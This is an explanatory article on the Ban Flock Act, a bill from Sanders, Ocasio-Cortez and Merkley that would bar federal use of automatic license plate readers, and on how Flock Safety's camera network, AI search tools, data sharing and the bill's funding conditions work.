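# The Ban Flock Act: the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill against AI license plate cameras

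## How license plate cameras and Flock's network work

The Ban Flock Act is a bill in the US Congress that would bar federal agencies from using automatic license plate readers and withhold federal money from state and local governments that use them. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon released it on October 2, 2026 (Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act*, 2026). The bill is named after Flock Safety, an Atlanta company and the largest US vendor of these cameras, but it covers every vendor.

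A license plate reader, often called an ALPR or LPR, is a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and stores each sighting with its time and place. Schwartz and Alajaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, say in *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* that the US has had such cameras since 1998. They argue that AI and national data sharing have since turned scattered cameras into one tracking network.

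Flock entered the business late, in 2017, serving homeowners associations first and then police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. About 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies now lease its cameras. No federal law deals specifically with police use of plate readers, and state rules vary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). It also reports that every police department serving more than a million residents said it used readers, compared with about 22% of departments of all sizes. Those figures are old. They match the federal survey used in the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), which dates from 2020, when Flock was three years old.

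### From photograph to record

When a car passes a Flock camera on a roadside pole, the camera photographs it and sends the image to the cloud, where machine-learning software reads the plate, according to a Flock Safety sales brochure. This is the system's first use of AI. Simple character recognition reports whatever letters and numbers it finds, but Flock trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states, including stacked and undersized characters, and retrains them weekly, according to its chief executive in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). Each reading gets a confidence score. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes freelancers in the Philippines who help train the AI by sorting and labeling footage of vehicles and people in the US.

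The software also uses AI to classify cars by body type, make, color and distinguishing features, a function that Flock markets as "Vehicle Fingerprint". Police may therefore still be able to find a record of a car whose plate is muddy or missing.

According to Flock Safety's policy on plate reader data, the stored record holds images of the plate and vehicle, the plate number and state, the vehicle's characteristics, the date, the time and the camera's location. The record contains no name, address or driver identity, according to the company's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026), but police can use the plate number to look up the registered owner in state motor vehicle files.

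Flock Safety says that it does not use facial recognition and that its readers do not identify who is inside a vehicle, but this applies only to Flock's own software. The Congressional Research Service notes that facial recognition might identify people in images from plate readers in general. An agency with a separate face-matching tool could in principle try it on a picture that shows a driver.

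Flock Safety says customers cannot open a live feed from a plate reader, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the cameras, wrote that Flock had announced live feeds and 15-second clips from those same devices. Whether the readers provide video matters because a clip of a street shows much more than a still photo of a tailgate.

### Hot lists

The software checks each plate it reads against hot lists, which are lists of plates to watch for. Some come from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's shared file of stolen cars and wanted people. Others come from alerts for missing children and older adults, and customers can add their own lists. Hot lists can also cover people who are not criminal suspects. The sample alerts in the Flock Safety brochure include one for a suspended student entering a campus and one for a known sex offender.

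When a plate matches, nearby officers get a notification with the location. The software uses AI to read the plate, but the comparison itself is simple text matching. According to Langley, the system matches the issuing state as well as the number and holds back low-confidence readings, and an officer is then supposed to confirm the plate by eye before stopping anyone. Flock's definition of an alert also includes matches on vehicle characteristics, which depend on how the software classifies the car's appearance.

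The system also keeps records of cars that aren't on a hot list, which is nearly all of them. Most of the dispute over the cameras is about those records.

### Searching the records

An officer can later search the stored sightings by time and place, using a full, partial or temporary plate number, according to another Flock Safety brochure. This too is an ordinary database search, and it returns dated photographs from known locations. An audit log records who ran each search, when and for what stated reason. Since December 2025, the officer has also had to choose an offense type from a standard federal classification, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026). By the end of 2026, Flock will also require a case code, except for emergency searches, which an administrator must review afterward.

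An officer who has no plate number can use Flock's AI search tool, FreeForm, which takes a description in plain English and uses image recognition to find matches. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* gives the examples of a blue SUV with a racing stripe and a white F-150 with a ladder in the back. According to Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, the tool searches both video and plate reader records, can include cameras that other agencies share, and can send alerts on new matches.

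The same tool can search for people. The ACLU had only inferred this, reasoning that a search by description could reach anything in the frame, including passengers and bystanders. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* then supplied records showing that police had run at least hundreds of searches for individuals, including a heavy-set man in a black and white hat and a person on a skateboard. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Searches for people typically covered fewer cameras than vehicle searches do, though some covered many hundreds at once. Flock publicly describes the capability in *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster*, which lists a clothing detail among the things a hospital guard might start a search from. A claim of "no facial recognition" therefore does not rule out searching for a person by build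 and clothes.

Another Flock product, Flock Nova, connects vehicles to people. A user types a name, phone number or plate, and Nova returns linked entries from police reports, dispatch logs, jail data, public records and plate readers, according to Flock Safety's *One Platform, One Picture, One Clear Mission*. It also maps relationships between suspects, places and vehicles, according to Flock Safety's *Flock Nova*, and takes in "open-source intelligence", meaning material anyone can find online. Flock calls the product AI-powered but doesn't specify in its marketing which of these functions depend on AI. Flock Safety's *The Future of Public Safety Technology is Almost Here* invites agencies to join a waitlist for Nova.

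The information above comes from Flock. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* reports, based on leaked audio, that Flock planned to use data from brokers and breaches so that police could "jump from LPR to person". The audio is evidence of what Flock planned to build, but it doesn't establish what police can use today.

In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, testimony for the ACLU before a Senate subcommittee, Marlow (2026) argued that no number of human reviewers could get through tens of billions of scans a month, and that AI makes it routine to work out from sightings alone which doctors, churches or political meetings a driver visits. He gave the example of a car near a church every Tuesday at 8 p.m., when Alcoholics Anonymous meets there. Finding that pattern barely requires AI, since anyone who searched one plate over a month and read the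 results could spot it. AI matters more when nobody has a plate in mind and the user wants to find which of many thousands of cars fit a profile. Marlow gave a hypothetical example of this, in which a user asks for the ten most suspicious vehicles at a senator's rally.

Flock says its readers do not continuously track people or vehicles. This is literally true because a fixed camera records a car only as it passes. How close a set of sightings comes to continuous tracking depends on how many cameras are along the route, how long the records are kept and how many agencies share them.

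### Searching across agencies

In a network search, one agency searches the camera records of many others. Customers can share their records with a single named agency, with all agencies inside a radius such as ten miles, across the state, or nationwide, according to one version of Flock Safety's page on ICE. The ACLU reports that Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon 75% of its police customers had enrolled in the nationwide option, called the National Lookup Tool.

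Thousands of outside agencies searched Virginians' records more than 7 million times in twelve months, according to the ACLU's account of local reporting. Much of that total probably comes from officers elsewhere running nationwide searches, each of which reaches every agency that shares its records. About 3,000 of the searches, or roughly 0.04%, related to immigration.

The same searches can include private cameras, because a business or homeowners association may share its Flock cameras with any police agency that has signed an agreement with Flock. Since August 2026, Flock has been introducing a filter that lets one city limit how another uses its cameras, for example by allowing searches for stolen cars and violent crime but not immigration enforcement. Private owners do not have that filter yet.

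### Who owns the records and how long they last

Flock says customers own their data and decide who sees it. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, read the company's standard contract of February 2026 and found that it gave customers formal title to the data but gave Flock the exclusive right to control the "method, timing, format, and medium" of access. The contract also no longer included an earlier promise not to sell customer data.

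Flock revised the terms in August. In *Building on Trust*, Flock's chief legal officer says that the contract now rules out selling customer data and that the company has never sold any (Haley, 2026). Flock also gave up a right to disclose customer information at a government agency's request when someone faced imminent harm; the customer now makes that decision. Haley did not list the clause on control of access among the main changes, and the new terms do not change separately negotiated contracts.

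The retention period, the time before the system deletes a sighting, has usually been 30 days. Flock set that default when it started, and customers could choose a longer or shorter period where law or local policy called for one. On August 13, 2026, Flock cut the default to seven days. The new default applies only to new law enforcement customers, although Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) and other outlets reported it as a new standard. Existing police customers keep their current periods unless they choose to switch, and private customers keep theirs too, so 30 days is still the better assumption for most cameras now on the roads.

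Langley defends the shorter period by citing a finding that over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. That figure excludes searches with a full plate, the kind that follow a known car.

For longer investigations, Flock offers "Evidence Mode", which preserves selected records past the deadline. Marlow (2026), in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, called the seven-day default a possible step in the right direction, though longer than the 48 hours the ACLU recommends. He said its value depends on what Evidence Mode saves. If it saves only the hits police judge to be evidence in a specific case, the change may help. If it saves everything a search touches, a nationwide query could preserve records of many people whom nobody suspects. Langley's description, in which detectives preserve specific data for an active investigation,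 suggests the narrower reading.

### How federal agencies reach local records

Federal agencies can contract with Flock directly. Its federal customers include national parks, Veterans Affairs hospitals and military bases. Flock has also run seven trials with federal agencies, all now over. The FBI had one from July 2021 to July 2023. Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had one from March to May 2025, and Customs and Border Protection had one that ended on August 24, 2025. The next day, Flock's chief executive acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that some of the company's public statements about federal agencies had been inaccurate. Flock says it no longer offers such trials and has no contract with ICE. Federal agencies can also run readers without local help, as Customs and Border Protection does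 at ports of entry.

A federal agency with a Flock account can also ask local agencies, one at a time, to share their cameras directly. Flock removed federal accounts from statewide and nationwide searches in August 2025. It says that federal sharing is off by default, and since January 2026 a local administrator has been able to turn all of it off with one setting. Flock also blocks federal agencies from requesting access in California and Virginia, where state law forbids it. In *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards*, Flock argues for keeping direct sharing available elsewhere because refusing to work with federal investigators in urgent cases would cause delays and deaths.

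Neither of those controls applies when a local officer runs the search for a federal agency, because the officer has a valid account and the agency doesn't need one. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* documents the practice at a state wildlife agency. At the end of January 2026, thousands of agencies around the country were sharing their cameras with it. In the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*, a state trooper says ICE will call about a man who drives a known vehicle, and the trooper then checks when and where that vehicle tends to appear.

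Flock uses a filter to block searches when the officer enters an immigration-related reason. The filter is automatic where state law requires it and optional elsewhere, and it can check only the reason entered. ICE can therefore still get search results indirectly, even if, as Flock says, it has no direct access to the system.

### The size of the network

Flock says it has 120,000 cameras, and their output is usually put at more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. Both numbers appear in the announcement of the bill. A car is counted each time a camera scans it, and the total comes to about 57 scans a month for every person in the country, according to Marlow's testimony. Dividing 20 billion by 120,000 gives roughly 167,000 scans per camera per month, or about 5,500 a day. That averages one scan every 16 seconds around the clock, though a camera at the gate of a subdivision will record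 far fewer cars than one on a main road.

The number of Flock cameras is in dispute. On September 23, 2026, the security researcher Joshua Michael published a map showing more than 170,000 Flock cameras in use and about 300,000 connected devices of all kinds (Smalley, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*). Michael says he pulled location data from Flock's mapping system using an access token he found exposed on the company's website in November 2025. A volunteer count on an advocacy group's public map is lower. According to the Congressional Research Service, the map showed over 137,000 plate readers from all vendors at the end of August 2026, more than 80% of them Flock's. That makes at least 110,000 Flock cameras.

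A volunteer map misses cameras that nobody has spotted, so its total is a minimum and is consistent with either figure. Michael's data came from inside Flock's systems, which makes it more credible, but the count may include Flock's video cameras as well as its plate readers. If all 170,000 are plate readers and the monthly total is right, the average falls to about 3,900 scans a day per camera. Local officials do not always know how many cameras are in their area either. St. Lucie County in Florida found 14 Flock cameras that it had not known about or permitted.

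Flock's main competitors are Motorola Solutions, which sells readers under the Vigilant name, Axon, and Verkada, which makes cloud-connected security cameras. Their products overlap with Flock's in the most criticized features. Tice (2025), writing for Motorola Solutions, introduced an AI assistant that finds vehicles from a plain-English description, much as Flock's FreeForm does. Smalley reports that some police departments have recently dropped Flock and signed with another vendor.

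## What the Ban Flock Act would do

The Ban Flock Act would stop federal agencies from using license plate readers, but it would not make the cameras illegal for anyone else. A town willing to give up federal money could keep its cameras, and private owners could keep theirs in any case.

### From pledge to bill

Sanders began his campaign against Flock with a post on X on August 18, 2026, saying the company was "always watching" and had installed nearly 100,000 cameras, according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Warns Americans Are Being Tracked by 120,000 AI Cameras* (2026). Several members of Congress had already proposed limits on how federal agencies buy, access or fund plate readers. Two days after the post, The Washington Times (2026) reported that none of those proposals would have prohibited the cameras.

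On August 26 Sanders published a longer statement and pledged to introduce legislation. Left-leaning Tempe and right-leaning Cave Creek, both in Arizona, ended their Flock contracts the same day, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of the company, Fortune (2026) reported. On September 30 Hawley announced a bill to regulate the cameras. Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and Merkley released their bill two days later. Sanders preferred a ban because he thought the cameras would be hard to regulate effectively, according to Meyer's Washington Post article *Bipartisan backlash against a technology that has been abused by law enforcement* (2026).

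It is unclear whether the three have introduced the bill in either chamber. Most news outlets report that they introduced or filed it, but in their own press release the three say that they "released" it. To introduce a bill, a member submits it to the House or Senate, which gives it a number and usually sends it to a committee. *Sanders, AOC and Merkley Target Flock Cameras With Federal Ban Bill* (Williams, 2026) links to the text on Ocasio-Cortez's website, where the file name is that of a House draft and has no bill number. The Senate had also left Washington by October 1 for the midterm campaign, though members can introduce bills at some of the brief sessions held during a recess. Either way, every bill that has not passed dies when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce it in the next Congress.

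### An earlier bill with the same design

The Ban Flock Act closely resembles the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Merkley helped introduce in June 2020 and Sanders also backed. That bill would bar federal agencies from acquiring, possessing, accessing or using systems that recognize people by their faces or other bodily traits, and from using information from someone else's system. Only an explicit act of Congress could create an exception. State and local governments would lose certain public safety grants unless they had a similar ban, and individuals and state officials could sue over violations. Supporters reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but Congress has never passed it.

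Local bans also preceded the federal proposal in 2020. Boston's city council voted to ban government use of facial recognition the day before Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts announced the 2020 bill, according to Common Dreams (2020). Pressley argued partly that the technology was inaccurate, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and citing its high error rates for Black women. Better software could in principle answer that objection. But the main objection to plate readers is that they record where everyone drives, and greater accuracy would make them more effective at it.

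### The ban on federal use

The bill would bar federal agencies from acquiring, possessing, accessing or otherwise using license plate readers, according to TechRadar's *US lawmakers led by Bernie Sanders introduce the Ban Flock Act*. The facial recognition bill uses the same four verbs. The ban would also cover the data that plate readers collect, Williams and Meyer report.

The bill's coverage of data is essential because federal agencies often get sightings from local police without operating a camera. If the bill covered only the devices, ICE could still ask a state trooper where a car had been. With data included, ICE could not lawfully use the answer. Violations would be hard to detect, though, because the audit log would record the trooper's search and the reason typed for it, but not a phone call to ICE afterward.

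The ban would also end some less criticized uses of plate readers. National parks, Veterans Affairs hospitals and military bases would have to give up their Flock cameras, and Customs and Border Protection would have to stop reading plates at ports of entry unless Congress authorized it. The FBI could not carry out a plan to spend $36 million on nationwide plate reader access, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) cited in May when it urged Congress to restrict the cameras. Federal agencies also could not legally buy sightings from a private company, since those records are also plate reader data.

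The reported exceptions are toll collection and any use that Congress later authorizes. If there are no others, an FBI team searching for a kidnapped child could not ask local police for camera sightings of the suspect's car, even with a warrant. Local police could still search for the car themselves if their town had kept its cameras. They could probably keep using the FBI's lists of stolen cars and wanted people, because the FBI doesn't need a plate reader to send those out. But if a camera matched a car to a federal fugitive, the bill might prevent the local officer from telling the FBI where it was.

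### What counts as a reader

The bill applies to every vendor, but it is less clear which kinds of camera it covers. Red-light and speed cameras also photograph license plates, and some of these systems use software to read the plates while others rely on a person.

The ACLU's *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), a proposal for local governments, defines a reader as a system, software or algorithm that converts images of plates into computer-readable data. Taken alone, that definition would include a speed camera whose software reads the plate of a speeding car, but not one that only takes a picture for a clerk to read. The Ban Flock Act may use different words, but any definition based on what the software does will have the same problem.

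A Republican bill has already raised this concern. King (2026) reported in *Republican Anti-Flock Bill Might Ban All Automated Traffic Enforcement* that the bill would withhold money from municipalities that use federal funds for red-light or speed cameras, as well as for Flock's.

The toll exemption suggests that the Ban Flock Act might also cover traffic enforcement cameras. Many toll roads photograph the plates of cars without a transponder and send the owner a bill. The sponsors would have little reason to exempt those cameras unless the bill's definition otherwise covered them, and a definition that covers toll cameras would probably cover many speed cameras too. The exemption could also be a precaution. Representatives Scott Perry and Chuy García offered an amendment to a highway bill in May that, according to EPIC, had the same exception for tolls, so the Ban Flock Act's sponsors may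 simply have followed it.

New York City, part of which Ocasio-Cortez represents, uses cameras to enforce speed limits near schools. If the bill's definition covers them and has no exception for traffic enforcement, the city would have to choose between those cameras and its federal money. Cities that use plate readers to find cars with unpaid parking tickets would face the same choice.

The definition could also be too narrow for the sponsors' purposes. A video camera that let police search by description, without reading plates, would fall outside the ACLU's definition. If the Ban Flock Act's definition is similar, a police department could replace its plate readers with such cameras and keep much of its ability to find cars. TechRadar reports that some members of the public have said the bill should go beyond plate readers.

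### The two limits on federal money

The first limit would stop anyone from using federal funds to buy plate readers, according to Ludwig (2026), *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*, in Truthout. On its own, this limit would be easy to get around, because a police department that had paid for cameras with a federal grant could pay for them from its own budget and spend the grant on patrol cars. The word "purchasing" also matters, because Flock's police customers generally lease their cameras rather than purchase them in the ordinary sense. Representative Thomas Massie's competing bill, H.R. 10221, explicitly covers subscriptions and data-sharing arrangements, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026).

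The second limit, the funding condition, is much stronger. It would apply to federal money unrelated to cameras. Ludwig names five departments whose financial assistance would be at risk (Transportation, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, and Homeland Security), though the list may not be complete. The facial recognition bill put only certain public safety grants at risk. Under the Ban Flock Act, a city could also lose money for buses and housing. Whether a state could lose its Medicaid money, the largest federal payment to states, depends on how the bill defines financial assistance.

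Published accounts differ on what a government must do to keep the money. According to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's press release, the bill would block funding from state and local governments "that use this technology". Cox (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage*, describes the condition the same way, as do Smalley and Williams. On that reading, a town without cameras would keep the money. But Ludwig writes that only governments with laws or policies prohibiting plate readers could continue to receive it. Meyer also reports that federal agencies could not make grants to state and local governments "unless they put similar bans in place".

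Ludwig and Meyer are very likely right that a government would have to prohibit the readers to get federal money. The larger number of outlets reporting the first version is weak evidence for it, because Cox and Smalley both cite the sponsors' press release. That release is also consistent with the stricter version, under which governments that use readers would get no money, but it omits the effect on governments that neither use nor prohibit them. The facial recognition bill also supports the stricter version, because it would require a state or local government to comply with a law or policy substantially similar to the federal ban. That matches Ludwig's "laws or policies" and Meyer's "similar bans".

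### What this means for three towns

The two readings have different consequences for a town that has no cameras and has never voted on them.

| Town | If the condition depends on use | If the condition requires a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Has cameras | Loses the money unless it stops using them | Loses the money unless it stops using them and prohibits them |
| Has neither cameras nor a ban | Keeps the money | Loses the money until it adopts a ban |
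| Has a ban | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |

The middle row probably describes most American towns. About 7,000 law enforcement agencies lease Flock cameras, while the Census Bureau counts nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. Some of these places use other vendors' readers, and others rely on a county sheriff who has cameras. But many small towns have never had a reason to legislate on license plate readers, and under the stricter condition they would all have to act.

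A town without cameras could comply easily. The council could pass a short ordinance, or perhaps the police chief could issue a written policy, since a policy is enough according to Ludwig's account. Tempe's case is less certain. It has turned off its readers and said it won't look for another vendor, so it would keep its funding if the condition depended on use. Under the stricter condition, it might lose that funding unless its stated intention not to buy cameras counts as a policy prohibiting them.

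A town with cameras would have to end its contract and would lose access to the network, even if it had strict rules on their use. New Hampshire, for example, lets police use plate readers but requires them to delete a sighting within three minutes unless the plate matches a hot list. That limit is far shorter than the 48 hours the ACLU recommends, but the law still permits plate readers, so the state would apparently have to replace it with a ban or lose the money.

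A town that bans plate readers could still lose federal money if its state does not ban them, because much of that money reaches towns through state governments. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, for instance, pays community development grants directly to larger cities but sends the money for smaller places to the states. Those smaller places could lose their grants if the state police used plate readers, unless the bill lets the money bypass the state. It is also unclear whether a state would have to stop its towns from using readers, or only its own agencies.

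A local ban would not keep a town's residents out of the network. The town can restrict its own police, but the county sheriff or the next town might have cameras on the same roads, and those would still record residents who drove past.

### The right to sue

Individuals and state attorneys general could sue over violations, according to Meyer. Cox, Ludwig and Smalley all describe these as lawsuits against the federal government. Federal agencies are generally immune from lawsuits unless Congress consents, so without an explicit provision, a person whose rights an agency had violated might be unable to enforce the ban. The attorneys general matter because few drivers will ever learn that a federal agent has looked them up, while a state has investigators and can ask its own police departments for their audit logs.

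According to these accounts, if a local police officer used the cameras to follow an ex-partner, the provision would not help the ex-partner, who would have to rely on state law or existing civil rights law. The accounts also describe no new right to sue Flock, so the company would face no claim under this part of the bill for supplying sightings to a federal agency, even if the agency could be sued for obtaining them illegally.

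The facial recognition bill would also be enforced by keeping illegally obtained information out of court. Meyer's account of the Ban Flock Act mentions no such rule. Without one, a federal prosecutor might be able to use a sighting that an agency obtained in violation of the act, and the defendant would have to argue that the Fourth Amendment or some other law excluded it.

### Exceptions that Congress could add later

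The bill would let Congress authorize police to use readers for a specific purpose, with privacy restrictions that include deleting the data after 48 hours, Ludwig reports. Congress could do this without the clause, since it can always pass a new law that overrides an old one, and the new law could set a longer retention period. The clause would mostly matter when Congress has not passed such a law, because an agency could not then claim that its general authority to investigate crimes, or a line in its budget, allowed it to use plate readers.

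This is why Ludwig describes the local bans the bill encourages as a "moratorium", the word used in the title of the facial recognition bill. The ban would have no end date, but the sponsors have written down the conditions under which Congress might relax it.

The 48-hour limit would leave hot lists working almost as they do now, because the software checks each plate as the car passes and does not need old records. Police could still look for a car that left the scene of a robbery the previous night, but they could not check whether a suspect's car had been near a burglary three weeks earlier. Nobody could search a month of sightings to find out which church or clinic a driver visits. Flock's new default is seven days, and Hawley's bill would set a limit of ten.

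### What would stay legal

A city could keep using plate readers if it paid for them itself and gave up federal grants. That might be an easy decision for a wealthy suburb that receives little federal money, but it would be much harder for a large city with federally funded transit and housing. The bill could therefore leave the cameras concentrated in places that can afford to lose the grants, though the money that states pass on to towns would complicate this.

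Ludwig notes that the bill would not ban private actors from using AI-powered surveillance, so homeowners associations, shopping centers and hospitals could also keep their Flock cameras. Many of these owners can share their cameras with the police. The ban on data would stop federal agencies from using that access. If a local ban only had to cover a city's own cameras, local police could take those down and still search the private ones, but not if it also had to cover data, as the federal ban does.

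## The case for ending government use of the cameras

Sanders told Meyer that the cameras were like making every American wear an ankle monitor, the device officers use to track some people on bail or probation. He said the country was "moving toward a surveillance state" in which a handful of giant companies profit by selling the government the power to follow everyone. He described the bill as an attempt to stop this before it is too late.

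The comparison to a court-ordered monitor works better as a point about whom the government watches, because plate readers don't follow anyone continuously. A court orders a monitor for one person, for a stated reason and usually for a limited time, while the cameras record every driver who passes, without a court order.

Merkley says in the sponsors' press release that privacy includes "the freedom to move around your community without every move being monitored". On that view, recording people's movements reduces their privacy even if nobody ever looks them up. Ocasio-Cortez went further at a town hall in Ithaca, New York, which had canceled its Flock contract in March. Meyer reports that she called it "unconscionable" that the cameras exist at all, an objection that even a very short retention period would not meet.

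### What a set of sightings reveals

Opponents of the cameras mostly accept that anyone on a sidewalk can write down a passing car's plate, but they argue that many sightings together reveal things that no single one does. The ACLU's campaign page, *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, mentions visits to doctors and churches, the protests someone attends, and the people they visit or ride with.

Marlow, the ACLU lawyer who testified before Hawley's subcommittee on September 23, argued that the cameras' records do harm even when nobody searches them. In his example, a drinker who knows about the town's cameras skips an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, afraid that the government or an insurance company will find out. Marlow used this to answer the saying that people who do nothing wrong have nothing to fear, since going to the meeting is lawful and good for everyone. He said that mass surveillance benefited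 the East German state mainly by frightening everyone else, more than by catching a few lawbreakers.

The example is hypothetical, and the insurer is its least convincing part, because Flock says it has never sold customer data. But a chilling effect depends on what drivers believe, so a false belief would also keep the drinker home. The effect also requires that people know about the cameras, so the ACLU's own publicity may be making it stronger.

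Marlow also warned that AI could help police guess whether a driver is an immigrant or a gun owner. Tech Policy Press's *Unless Flock Is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow Even More Pervasive* adds that taking a back road or driving at odd hours could become an AI-generated reason to pull someone over. These are predictions, but the ACLU cites one actual case of the kind Marlow fears, in which Kansas police used Flock to pursue a man who had written an op-ed criticizing their department.

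### Records of people nobody suspects

Marlow began his testimony by asking how governments in a country founded on liberty came to track people's cars when "virtually none of us are suspected of committing a crime". His premise is that police should have a reason to suspect someone before they collect information about them. With plate readers, police store everyone's movements first and decide later whose to look at. Hawley made the same point more lightly at the hearing, saying "I'm sure we're all in the database", according to Figueroa (2026) in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*.

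This argument would hold even if the records revealed nothing of interest. But it supports quick deletion about as well as it supports a ban. Someone who objects only to the stockpile of records could accept a rule like New Hampshire's three-minute limit. Justifying a ban also requires either Merkley's view that the monitoring itself is wrong or doubt that governments will follow the deletion rule.

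### Consent

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez both say that people never agreed to this surveillance. Drivers cannot opt out, since the law requires a visible plate and most Americans need a car. However, elected councils and sheriffs approved many of the cameras, and the public used to be more supportive. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 45% of Americans supported police use of plate readers in their communities and 33% opposed it, according to Sullum (2026) in Reason's *A New Bill Reflects the Bipartisan Backlash Against Flock-Enabled Mass Surveillance*. By late August 2026, 38% supported it and 46% opposed it.

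Marlow makes a stronger version of the argument. He said that vendors sold the cameras to police departments one at a time, so that a national network "crept up on us slowly and silently". A council that approved a dozen cameras to find stolen cars did not vote to let thousands of other agencies search their records, and Congress never voted on the network. Police in Syracuse, New York, shared the city's records through Flock's nationwide system by mistake, and the records were open to 4.4 million searches in a single year, according to the ACLU of Indiana. The city canceled its contract when this came out.

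In *Wisconsin Needs a Statewide ALPR Ban*, McCray Jones (2026) argues for a state law because a town's ban does not protect its residents when they drive elsewhere. The same reasoning would apply to a state's ban, which helps explain why the sponsors want Congress to act.

### Profit from wider collection

Plate readers have been in use since the 1990s, but Marlow attributed their rapid spread in the past several years to AI and venture capital. Investors want very large returns, he argued, and the industry can deliver them only by installing more cameras, keeping data longer and sharing more of it. The ACLU puts Flock's venture funding at nearly $1 billion and says this funding has locked the company into trading privacy for profit.

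The argument fits camera numbers and data sharing well, because Flock earns more when it leases more cameras, and each new customer that shares its records makes the network more useful to the others. It fits how long data is kept less well, since Flock cut its default for new police customers to seven days in August, though only under heavy public pressure. Ocasio-Cortez's version, that companies are "weaponizing this data against working people to make record profits", is harder to support because Flock makes its money mainly by supplying cameras and software to police departments, businesses and homeowners associations.

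She also blames money for the lack of federal action, telling the Ithaca audience that Washington "is bought and paid for". Meyer reports that Flock spent $430,000 on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and hired two more firms in August.

### Why a ban and not rules

These complaints could all lead to regulation, but Sanders wants a ban because he thinks that once a tool this powerful is widely used, it will be "very hard to bring it back". In *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, Stanley (2025) gives a reason to expect this, writing that mass surveillance always expands beyond the uses that first justified it. "Always" is too strong, but Flock's products have gone from reading plates to finding people by their clothes.

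Events in 2026 show that towns can still drop Flock. Common Dreams cites a count of 82 Flock contracts that ended between August 2021 and May 2026, nearly half of them in the last five months. The ACLU's page lists about 20 more places that dropped, suspended or turned down Flock in August 2026 alone. In Arizona, Tempe and Cave Creek were at least the ninth and tenth local governments to drop or restrict it within a year, according to Fortune. The places that left are still a small share of Flock's police customers, and some only changed vendors. Sanders could also reply that quitting will be harder in ten years, when detectives have come to rely on the system.

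According to the ACLU, Marlow told the senators that the best privacy protection is to ban the readers. The ACLU had written in August that making such a system fully protective of civil liberties is "difficult, if not impossible". It doesn't rule out regulation, however, and in February it published model legislation with strict limits on the cameras. Its Indiana affiliate recommends such bills where a city or state insists on having the cameras.

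The main argument for ending government use of the cameras is that the usual safeguards depend on the people they are meant to restrain. The ACLU says officers got past an earlier filter on search reasons by typing something vague or meaningless. An audit works only if the person doing it is honest. McCray Jones points to Milwaukee, where prosecutors charged a detective with misusing Flock. The department had assigned that detective to investigate another officer's misuse of it.

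Some opponents on the right think rules would make matters worse. Jake Hoffman, a Republican state senator in Arizona, opposed a bill to regulate the cameras because it would have given legal approval to what he considers an unreasonable search. He also thought its exceptions were so broad that its limits would have little effect. He told the Arizona Daily Star that police could claim urgent circumstances "on almost everything" and would constantly use an exception for human trafficking, because whole task forces work on nothing else.

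### The case from the right

Conservative opponents usually start by arguing that government power should be limited. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who joined Massie in introducing the Flock-Off Act, said constitutional rights do not change even if technology does, according to the Office of Representative Burlison's *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce Legislation to Defund Surveillance State Cameras* (2026). Massie said cities and police departments had turned their communities "into a version of 1984" and that federal taxpayers should not have to pay for it. His point about taxpayers is separate from privacy and, by itself, gives no reason to stop a town from buying cameras with its own money.

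Others on this side object to particular intrusions. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, persuaded a city in Arkansas to move a plate reader directly in front of a family's home. The camera had photographed their driveway and part of their front yard whenever a vehicle passed, and the family whenever they left or came back, according to the Institute for Justice (2025). At the Senate hearing, which a Republican chaired, Marlow of the ACLU raised the issue of gun ownership.

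Ross Teeple, the Republican sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, was a Flock customer who had once praised the cameras. On August 5 he told county leaders that he was ending the Flock contract because Fourth Amendment concerns outweighed any potential benefit, according to *Pinal County scraps Flock camera contract over 'serious Fourth Amendment concerns'* (Weiss, 2026). Testifying seven weeks later at the same hearing as Marlow, he said that if police use private camera networks to log innocent people's habits without a warrant, "we are paving the way to an AI-driven surveillance state". He also accused Flock of "disinformation … and dishonesty" about its cameras, according to *Pinal County sheriff accuses Flock of 'dishonesty' about its cameras* (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

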